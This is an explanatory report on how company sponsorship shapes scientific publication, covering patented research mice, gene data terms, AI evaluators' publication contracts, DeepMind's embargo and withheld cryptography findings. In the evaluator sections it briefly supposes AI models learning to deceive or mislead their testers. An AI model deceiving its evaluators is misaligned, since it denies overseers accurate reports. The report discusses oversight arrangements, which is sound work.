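| Papers without a company co-author | +1% (could be chance) |

The data are consistent with anything from a 7 per cent fall to a 13 per cent rise in the total number of papers. The 25 per cent rise in papers with company co-authors amounts to about one extra paper per scientist every ten years, because the scientists averaged only 0.4 such papers a year. The gain lasted, however, and between 2015 and 2024 funded scientists published 37 per cent more such papers than the others did.

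Hünermund and colleagues found no sign in the keywords, journals and abstracts of the scientists' papers that they had moved to different topics. The rise in papers written with companies came mainly from public research institutes, where such papers increased by 50 per cent. The 15 per cent increase among university scientists could be due to chance.

The study by Hünermund and colleagues is the best evidence that a joint project with a company need not reduce a scientist's output. It covers projects partly funded by governments, with small companies as the main partners, and a company that pays the full cost may get stricter terms. The unfunded applicants could also get other grants, including from companies, so the study compares one programme with whatever else these scientists did. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had delayed or withheld a result.

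### Why a rising count can hide withheld results

Suppose a laboratory gets ten publishable results a year from public grants and publishes nine. A company then pays for two more researchers. The laboratory now gets 14 results a year and publishes 11, and the sponsor keeps the other three secret. Published papers have risen by 22 per cent, and unpublished results have tripled.

Other scientists still gain two papers a year, so the company's money has added to public knowledge. This is not true if the missing results matter more than the extra ones, for instance because they show that the sponsor's product fails. Counting the papers would give the same 22 per cent in both cases.

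Delay is even harder to see in a count of papers. If a laboratory that submits four papers a year starts holding each one for six months, it will submit two in the first year and four in each later year. Over a decade, it will submit 38 papers instead of 40, although every paper will be half a year late. In the German survey by Czarnitzki and colleagues, researchers who reported a contractual delay had published about as many papers as those who reported no restriction.

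A partial publication ban does not change the number of papers, because a paper published without its recipe still counts as one paper. The number of papers with company co-authors is a particularly poor measure of openness, because these papers contain results that the company was willing to see published. Their number can rise even if the company blocks everything else. *What, Me Worry?* objects more broadly to judging company-funded science by the number of papers.

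Counting papers can therefore show only whether company involvement stops academics from producing them, and at moderate levels it mostly doesn't. To find out whether restrictions harm science, researchers have to look at what other scientists do when they cannot freely use a result.

### The patented mice

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue, and Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), scientists needed costly licences to use the mice and had to send DuPont annual progress reports. DuPont also claimed rights over their later discoveries. These terms resemble those of a demanding sponsor, although DuPont was not paying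 for the research.

Eugene Russo, in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*, reported that scientists had complained for months before the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached a deal with DuPont. NIH's *Memorandum of understanding* (1998) took effect that July and covered Cre-lox, and a second agreement covered Onco mice about a year later. Academics could then get either kind of mouse from a non-profit laboratory by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee. DuPont gave up its claims on academics' later discoveries but, as NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* states, could still earn money from commercial uses.

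Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in *Of Mice and Academics*, treated the agreements as a natural experiment. Their method had four steps.

1. They matched each mouse to the paper that first described it. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite this paper, so its citations are a record of the research done with the mouse. The final sample had 2,171 mice, with papers from 1987 to 1998.
2. They divided the mice into those that the agreements covered, about a tenth of the total, and the rest. The comparison group was mostly knock-out mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene by a method outside the agreements.
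3. They compared how citations to each group changed after the agreements.
4. They looked at who was citing the papers and what the new research was about.

The comparison group accounts for the usual decline in interest in a mouse. Suppose a Cre-lox paper had ten citations a year before the agreement and nine afterwards, while a similar knock-out paper went from ten to six. Without the agreement, the Cre-lox paper would probably have dropped to six as well, so the estimated effect of the agreement is three extra citations a year.

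Research with the Cre-lox and Onco mice increased after the agreements, relative to the comparison group. Most of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had never cited the mouse before. The new papers appeared in a wider range of journals and used many more keywords that nobody had linked to that mouse, which suggests new lines of research. Citations to Cre-lox papers rose in basic research journals, and citations to Onco papers also rose in applied ones. Murray and colleagues connect this difference to the old restrictions. Scientists could get Onco mice but needed a separate licence as their work moved towards applications, whereas Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all.

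A plausible reason for the new lines of research is that laboratories will pay for a licence for an established project but not for an odd idea that may lead nowhere. The restrictions mainly prevented experiments that nobody had planned, so a survey of scientists already working with the mice would have missed most of the harm.

In the published version of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the number of new engineered mice after restrictions were loosened. This is evidence against the usual argument for restrictions, that nobody would create the tools without them. But most people who make such mice are academics, who have other reasons to do it, so the result may not apply to tools that companies develop.

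The study's weak point is its assumption that both groups of mice would have followed the same course without the agreements. Many scientists badly wanted to use Cre-lox, and its popularity might have grown even under the old terms. The assumption is more plausible because Onco mice, a different technology, show a similar pattern and because the agreements surprised the field. The agreements also lowered the price, removed a legal threat and made the mice easier to obtain at about the same time, so the study cannot show which change mattered most.

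### Patents on published findings

The effect of patenting a published finding can be studied in the same way, because the patent office usually grants the patent some years after the paper appears. The paper is public throughout, and only the legal right to use the finding changes. In *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge*, Murray and Stern compared 169 discoveries that had been both published and patented with unpatented papers from the same journal. After the grant, citations to the papers on the patented discoveries fell by 9 to 17 per cent relative to the expected number. The journal version (Murray and Stern, 2007) reports a fall of about 10 to 20 per cent.

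Murray and Stern call the fall in citations after a patent grant modest. It grew with time and was most noticeable for papers by authors in the public sector. Its cause is uncertain. Many academics don't know which patents they might be infringing, so those patents are unlikely to change what they work on. Interest in patented discoveries may also peak early and fade sooner, which could be mistaken for an effect of the grant.

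The economist Heidi Williams studied restrictions imposed by contract. Around 2000, the company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. When Celera sequenced a gene first, users of its data had to accept terms that limited redistribution and charged for commercial use. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project had sequenced over the same period. Celera's genes led to 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development, and the gap was still there in 2009.

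In later work, Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had no sizeable effect on follow-on research. The Celera study was also about human genes, so the terms on which an owner lets others use a finding may matter more than whether anyone owns it. In surveys, scientists have likewise complained more about getting materials and data than about patents.

### From a restricted tool to a delayed paper

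In all these cases, scientists could read about the finding but could not use it freely. This is very similar to a partial publication ban or a refusal to share materials after publication. The results from the mice and from Celera's genes are therefore reasonable evidence that both practices do harm, at least when many laboratories want the withheld information or materials.

A sponsor that delays a paper hides the finding from other scientists, so they cannot ask for a licence or look for a way around the restriction, and they may spend the time repeating the work. A month of delay could therefore hinder research more than a month of licence fees. But the delay ends when the paper appears, after which anyone can use the result, whereas DuPont's terms lasted for years.

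The harm to later research also depends on whether scientists return to a subject. A six-month delay sets research back six months if they wait, but the loss can last much longer if they start on something else. Research with DuPont's mice picked up when the terms improved, but research on Celera's genes still lagged years after the company's restrictions ended. Those restrictions lasted about two years at most, so even a fairly short restriction can do lasting damage.

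Delays can also add up. Suppose a line of research needs ten papers, each building on the one before, and sponsors hold back two of them for six months each. The last paper will appear a year late. If other teams can reach the next step without the delayed papers, the total delay will be shorter, and in a crowded field it may be close to zero.

Hundreds of laboratories were waiting for the engineered mice, but most papers are in less demand. Delaying a typical paper probably slows other scientists' work only a little, though a few delays slow it a lot. Companies have most reason to hold back results that rivals would find useful, so delayed papers may be more likely than papers in general to be ones that other scientists need.

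No published study appears to have directly measured how delays in publishing sponsored research affect later work. Researchers who knew when each manuscript was ready could check how often another team published the same result during the delay, and whether delayed findings led to fewer new projects than similar findings that the same laboratory published without delay. Counting citations after publication would not be enough, because it would miss work that other teams repeated before the findings were published.

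## Outside research that AI and technology companies support

Once DuPont relaxed its terms, any academic laboratory could get its mice for a small fee. Researchers who study social media or advanced AI often need something that only one company has, such as records of what users saw or a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. A company that supplies these is sponsoring research even if it pays no money, and it can usually stop whenever it likes.

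Most studies of AI and technology companies' support for outside research look at how common it is or whether researchers declare it. Much of the evidence about secrecy comes from a small group of outside organisations that test AI models for the companies that build them.

### Models, data and computing

In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues measured how much researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, rely on companies. They randomly sampled 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, one of the field's main conferences. Of these, 44 per cent had at least one company author, up from 24 per cent in 2019–2021.

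Of the 50 papers with only academic or government authors, 43 used a pre-trained model, which is already trained on a large amount of data and which others can adapt. Companies make nearly all of these models because training is expensive. Their share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Aitken and colleagues also examined the models, datasets and earlier results that mattered most to each paper. Companies helped produce more than three times as many of these as expected from their share of the field's papers, which was 13.3 per cent in 2022.

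Using a company's model does not by itself give the company any say over the paper. Researchers who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever their results, but those who use it on the company's computers are more exposed, because the company can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Aitken and colleagues did not separate these two situations, and they state that heavy reliance does not prove that companies control the field. Their figures also predate the spread of commercial chatbots as research tools.

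By their count, 47 of the 50 academic papers linked to public code or data, compared with only 33 of the 44 papers with a company author. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, some of those 44 papers may have had no academic authors, so the count does not show how often academics kept code private for a company partner.

### Undeclared ties in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, which Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues released in January 2026, counts ties between social media researchers and the companies that run the platforms. It covers 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals.

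The team looked for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. For each author, they recorded every year in which the author had worked for one of these companies, received its money or collaborated with its employees. They used OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They checked every funding and employment tie against another source. A paper counted as tied if at least one author had a tie within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

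| What the team found | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A company tie visible anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| A company tie, whether or not the paper mentioned it | 49% |

Authors had mentioned fewer than half of the ties. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had one. The team found no clear sign that authors were becoming more open about competing interests.

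The 49 per cent counts ties of any kind, not just company money. The most common tie was an earlier collaboration, and a scientist who once wrote a paper with somebody at Microsoft may not have thought of it as a competing interest. The figure could also be too low, because public records miss most funding. When the team read the CVs of journal editors, they found that public data showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

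Only 21 per cent of authors had a tie to a company, and the most heavily supported tenth accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Almost all authors with six or more papers in the sample had a tie. Of the 80 academics who had edited papers in the sample, 34 per cent also had one, and none of the published papers mentioned these editors' ties.

When the team included reviewers, it estimated that about 80 per cent of the papers had a company tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. This is the team's least certain figure because it assumes that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as the few who agreed to be named. The figure also counts ties as weak as a reviewer's old Google grant, which does not make a paper Google research.

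Papers with ties also got about twice as much attention as the others, counting citations, news stories and mentions in policy documents. That may be because the companies gave the authors data that nobody else had. The papers fell into five topics, and in three of them ties were about as common as in the whole sample. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies would presumably prefer scientists to study users' mistakes rather than platform design, but they may just have funded people who were already studying those mistakes.

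None of this measures delay or secrecy. The sample contains only published papers, so it could not include a study that a company had stopped.

### Influence without a contract clause

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, describes how companies can steer a field without suppressing anything. It calls one of the mechanisms "industrial selection". If half of the scientists in a field study users' choices, the other half study the design of platforms, and a company funds only the first half, the funded scientists can hire more students, publish more and go on to review other people's papers. After some years most of the literature is about users, although every scientist worked honestly and published everything.

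A company can also fund sound research on causes of a problem other than its own products, as Coca-Cola did with studies linking obesity to lack of exercise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in company support for "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. The labels may work, but research on them does not examine the platform's own design.

The most direct way for companies to restrict outside research is to limit access to data. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let academics collect large amounts of data automatically. X ended free access in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts. A survey about publication restrictions would miss studies that could not start because researchers lacked data.

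Bak-Coleman and colleagues rely on well-measured effects in medicine and tobacco research, but on individual examples for technology. They tried to fill that gap with a 2026 count. Industrial selection could explain the pattern of topics they found, but so could scientists choosing topics on which companies were willing to share data.

Computer science may be especially exposed. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, describes how companies can affect an academic's career at nearly every stage. They award grants, provide datasets and take on doctoral students as interns. They also sponsor the conferences where computer scientists publish, and their employees help choose the papers. Public funding does not avoid the problem, because funders often favour applicants who already have a company partner. Microsoft was a listed partner on more than £340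 million of grants from the British engineering council whose awards Banal-Estañol and colleagues studied.

Kirkham worries that academics who depend on companies in so many ways will avoid criticising them, even if no one asks them to. He proposes that universities stop counting company grants when they judge their staff, and give less credit for papers that large companies supported. Public funders would pair academics with companies only after awarding the grant, which would stop companies from choosing the academics they like. Journals and conferences would refuse a study if other qualified researchers could not have had the same access to the company's data.

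Some of these remedies would most hurt people with few other options, such as a doctoral student whose only usable data came from an internship. Kirkham also infers the chilling effect from the incentives rather than measuring it.

Neither he nor Aitken's and Bak-Coleman's teams asked AI academics whether a company had delayed or blocked a paper. The closest figure comes from the 2008 German survey, in which 60 per cent of company-funded engineers reported a ban, but the survey has no separate figure for AI.

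### The 2020 election studies

Kirkham's rule on access would have required journals to reject papers from the best-known collaboration between academics and a social media company. Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments that changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw, or paid them to stay off the platforms. The first papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

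The academics who led the papers had the final say over the analysis and wording and took no pay from Meta. The team registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result. Meta paid for the experiments, could raise legal and privacy objections, and kept control of the raw data, which its own employees handled.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed the project, judged the research trustworthy but did not think it a model for future partnerships. He published this assessment in *Science* as "Independence by permission". The academics could publish their findings only because Meta had agreed to it, and Meta could refuse next time. They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, so they could not request records they did not know about.

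Bak-Coleman and colleagues question how strictly the team tested for harm. In one experiment, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6 per cent lower among people who had left the platform. If leaving had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time, which is below the usual 5 per cent limit for significance. But the team was testing many outcomes, and at that limit about one in twenty tests will give a false alarm when there is no real effect. After a correction for this, the figure rose to 7.6 per cent and the result was no longer significant.

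Meta's researchers had used a limit of 10 per cent in an earlier study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. By that standard, the effect on votes would have counted even after the correction. However, the correction is normal good practice, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. The difference in limits reflects worse on Meta's earlier paper than on the election studies, which reported both figures.

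A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that people left the platform for only a few weeks, whereas polarisation or depression may build up over years of use. The experiments could therefore miss a harm even if nobody interfered with them.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

AI companies also let outside organisations test their models, often before release. Most of these evaluators are non-profits or small firms rather than university departments, but they depend on the company in the same way, and some have published their terms in detail.

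Publication terms vary widely. In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, listed several possible arrangements. They ranged from letting evaluators publish freely once the model is released to having the company review the report and publish it itself.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt lets evaluators use their work in academic publications only if OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. It also treats anything they learn from an unreleased model as confidential, including their own results. A looser excerpt exempts results that researchers obtained from the public version of a model. OpenAI wrote that it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy and that no payment depends on the findings. Several evaluators, including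 METR and Apollo Research, had published reports after such a review.

The University of Michigan refuses to give sponsors this kind of right under its "Review, Not Approve" policy. The excerpts also include no deadline for OpenAI's decision, whereas Michigan's terms begin with a 30-day review.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". By then, both companies had agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices with nearly the same access as employees. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the arrangement.

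In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff would carry information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

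Another person told Reuters that evaluators judging a model's risk may need information that the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, a company's training method is a valuable secret, but it may also be the reason the model learned to deceive its testers.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms until they understood its models. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over whole reports, that it normally cuts only confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large. Reuters' sources said that both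 companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get employee-like access and publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping some information private. One was safety, because malicious people could use the information. The other was that some information, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

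Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly.

### The terms of the first pilots

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as four organisations that would work inside the company. Two of them have described what they may publish, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo in terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

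| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of a report | Can the evaluator say so? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; what employees say, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |
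| New evaluators at Anthropic | The company reviews and signs off the report | Not stated |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. This protection matters because the worst disputes in medicine were about unwelcome results. It is limited, however, because a damaging result may rest on confidential evidence. Apollo could then publish the conclusion without the evidence, and readers could not check it.

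Transluce's terms include a partial publication ban. If Transluce found that only an internal model misled its testers, the public report could be entirely reassuring. The full version would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company would know. The ban may only delay publication if OpenAI later releases the model. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides the computing.

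Evaluators are more open about these limits than most doctors who publish company trials, whose articles seldom mention the publication terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions as essential to the pilot. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* it tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

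The companies' reasons fit the prediction that secrecy matters more where patents protect little. A delay for a patent ends soon after the filing, but a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret has no set date for disclosing it. In one of OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which it covers for as long as they remain secret. Evaluators are therefore more likely than university biologists to face permanent gaps in their reports, and less likely to face only a delay.

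Some of the evaluators' complaints concern limits on their access, which reduce a company's need to edit their reports. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

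## Research inside AI companies

AI companies employ their own scientists rather than sponsoring them, and employers have always had more say than sponsors over publication. Outside evaluators can negotiate publication terms before they start, but employees usually have to accept whatever policy the company adopts later. Company scientists still matter for academic research, because much of AI research has moved into companies and many of the people who moved there used to publish as academics do. Google researchers, for instance, invented and published the transformer, the design behind most of today's AI tools, and other companies profited from it before Google did.

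### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Authors now needed several approvals, as *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports. Papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, had to wait six months if Google considered them "strategic".

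ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that Google blocked papers containing sensitive information about Gemini, its family of models, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. Google also blocked some work on the weaknesses of other companies' models, to avoid looking hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies.

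Rivals could copy a training method from a published paper, but they would learn no technique from a report that Gemini lost a test. If the scientists' accounts are right, Google's policy partly protected its reputation, much as Boots protected its sales when it fought Betty Dong's paper.

DeepMind answered that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that the policy had changed. According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind also argued that the new process helps researchers by making things clear early on. That may be true, but early refusals are hard to detect, because a scientist who learns at the outset that a topic is too sensitive will probably choose another, leaving no delayed paper to count.

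The model by Gans and colleagues, in which a firm with weak patents allows less publication, applies directly to DeepMind. If a firm takes away the freedom to publish after hiring someone, the employee can ask for more money or leave. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some employees left because of the policy.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used it. She may be too pessimistic, since the embargo reportedly applied to generative AI and might not have covered a protein model. In Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a DeepMind researcher made the stronger point that the company would not publish the transformer today.

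Nobody appears to have reported since then that Google has lifted or shortened the embargo. In September 2026 Google opened the DeepMind Institute, an outlet for research on how advanced AI will affect society. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) lists economic policy and global access among the institute's first subjects. These are very different from the methods the embargo was meant to protect.

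Two months later, DeepMind staff in London were objecting to contract clauses that ban them for life from criticising the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens had joined a discussion group about the clauses. Google said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports, but the old contracts remain in dispute. The clauses are separate from the embargo on papers, but scientists who have signed one may think twice about complaining of a blocked paper.

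Outsiders can check very little of this. They can see when a DeepMind paper appeared but not when it was ready, and they cannot see blocked papers at all. Even a sharp fall in the number of papers would prove little, because Google gave more resources to product teams after DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another of the company's AI groups, in 2023.

### Start-ups without papers

In a July 2026 preprint, Ioannidis and colleagues looked at 317 AI start-ups valued at more than a billion dollars. More than half had no scientific paper led by their own staff.

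A low count of papers led by a company's staff does not show that the company is hiding discoveries. Many AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and may have no new science to report. The count also leaves out papers that a university scientist led with company co-authors.

Companies also publish outside journals, through blog posts, technical reports, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic described two new attacks on encryption methods in a post on its website, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). As with clinical trials, counting only journal articles can make companies look more secretive than they are. AI has no registry that lists every study, so nobody can count them all.

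These other outlets vary widely in how much readers can check. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public and repeat the tests, although the training data usually stay private. Readers of a technical report mostly have to take the company's word. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" in 2025 and followed it three weeks later with a six-page model card, a short summary of what a model can do and how the company tested it. In a letter described by Fortune (2025), British lawmakers complained that the card gave no substantive detail about external evaluations. They called the delay a "failure to honour" a promise Google had made at a summit. Google DeepMind defended its conduct.

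Outsiders can analyse some company figures without being able to reproduce them. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and Anthropic's chief scientist published the equivalent for Claude on 4 December. Companies usually keep such figures secret. According to 字母榜's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, both companies wanted the industry to agree on a way to limit the speed of AI development. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used OpenAI's figures to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. METR could not reproduce the figures themselves because OpenAI had measured the loss on its own private code.

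### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

In Lean, an author writes the theorem as a formal statement and then supplies the steps that prove it. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or steps it has already accepted. An outsider can therefore check the result without trusting Anthropic or even understanding the proof. She has to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no axioms of its own, and then run the checker.

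*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with his own computer checks. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version, more than 200 times shorter.

The code establishes that the theorem is true, and few scientific results are as open to inspection, but the search that produced the proof is much harder to examine. The code does not show how many approaches failed, how much computing the work took or how far Alpöge steered it. The public has his own account of his role, in which he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so other mathematicians can try the same approach on another conjecture only as customers,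 on the company's terms.

Anthropic had good reason to publish the proof. Proving a famous theorem with an AI model advertises the model, much as Galileo promoted the Medici by naming Jupiter's moons after them. The proof also gives rivals little help in building a better model.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Mathematical ability can also be used to break codes. Much internet encryption relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with existing computers. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, but none exists yet. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics, some of which use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

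Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had two sets of findings about encryption and handled them very differently. One was a quantum attack on some lattice problems, which unreleased Claude models had found. The other was weaknesses in encryption already in use, which the companies confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December.

| | Lattice attack | Weaknesses in current encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
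| Told before the public | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government, which briefed its British counterpart; at least one other company |
| Wait | 14 days after the cryptographers received it | No end date |
| Published | Four papers | That the weaknesses exist |
| Withheld | The models that found it | Which methods are weak, how the companies found out and exactly when |

Outsiders could judge the lattice attack for themselves. Anthropic shared it on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 specialists. Two weeks later, the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the weakest versions of the NIST standards. The attack matters because it means enlarging such systems in a certain way would add much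 less security than cryptographers had believed.

An Anthropic engineer had announced the panel's formation, so it was not wholly separate from the company. But the papers are public, and any cryptographer can repeat the estimate. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also concluded that the attack was an important theoretical advance but not a practical threat.

The public has only the companies' assurances about the second set. The companies wrote that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings.

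The British agency's chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His statement is some evidence of this, but the agency got its information from the US National Security Agency, and outsiders cannot tell whether British experts tested the attack themselves. The head of Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of internet traffic, said it had also received a briefing but could not share all the details.

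### What a partial warning gives away

On 2 December, three days before the joint statement, the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum encryption immediately. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency told operators to find and remove several older methods but did not say that anyone had broken those methods.

Experts began trying to infer the weakness from the advice. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that the weak point was probably a common type of encryption called 256-bit elliptic curves, and that the attack needed no quantum computer. If he is right, the warning revealed a good part of the secret, since a recommended fix often points to the weakness. But engineers may be hurrying to replace the wrong thing first if he is mistaken.

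*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes wilder rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to prove who owns a coin, fell by nearly 14 per cent at one point on 3 December, 字母榜 reports, though there was no public evidence that anyone had broken it. Some confusion was probably unavoidable, because publishing the attack in full could have done far more damage and saying nothing would have left systems exposed for longer. But the companies waited until 5 December to say that the findings were no immediate threat. They could have joined the agencies in saying so on the day of the warning.

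### Commercial reasons and security reasons

Security researchers have an established practice of telling the people who can fix a flaw, and giving them time to do so, before publishing it. The delay protects users and should end when they are safe. DeepMind's embargo, according to its scientists, protected Google's lead. The company didn't have to tell anyone outside about the results in the meantime, and it alone decided which papers had to wait.

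A company can have both security and commercial reasons for secrecy. The method a model used to find a weakness is useful to attackers and is also a valuable trade secret. Anthropic and OpenAI used their statement to defend their own research on breaking encryption, which they would like to continue. Government involvement is an imperfect safeguard because the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. However, the agency publicly called for replacing the older encryption methods, which is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for itself.

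The missing dates are the hardest omission to justify on security grounds. They might hint to attackers how difficult the search was, but they would mainly show how long the companies waited before telling anyone. They would also show which company was first, and the priority system rewards being first. The joint statement doesn't include a digital fingerprint either, which is a short code computed from the finished paper. A company can publish one to settle both questions without revealing the paper's contents. When the paper comes out, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the paper by the date it published the code.

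How long security can justify secrecy depends on how soon someone else will make the same discovery. Suppose a hostile group has a 5 per cent chance of finding the weaknesses each month. The chance that it had done so would be about 30 per cent by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems to post-quantum encryption, and 95 per cent after five years. An executive order from June 2026 gives the US government until 2031 to move its most important systems to post-quantum digital signatures.

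The true rate is unknown, but the two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Her argument supports doing the research but implies that secrecy will not last. Secrecy also cannot protect old messages, because the NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

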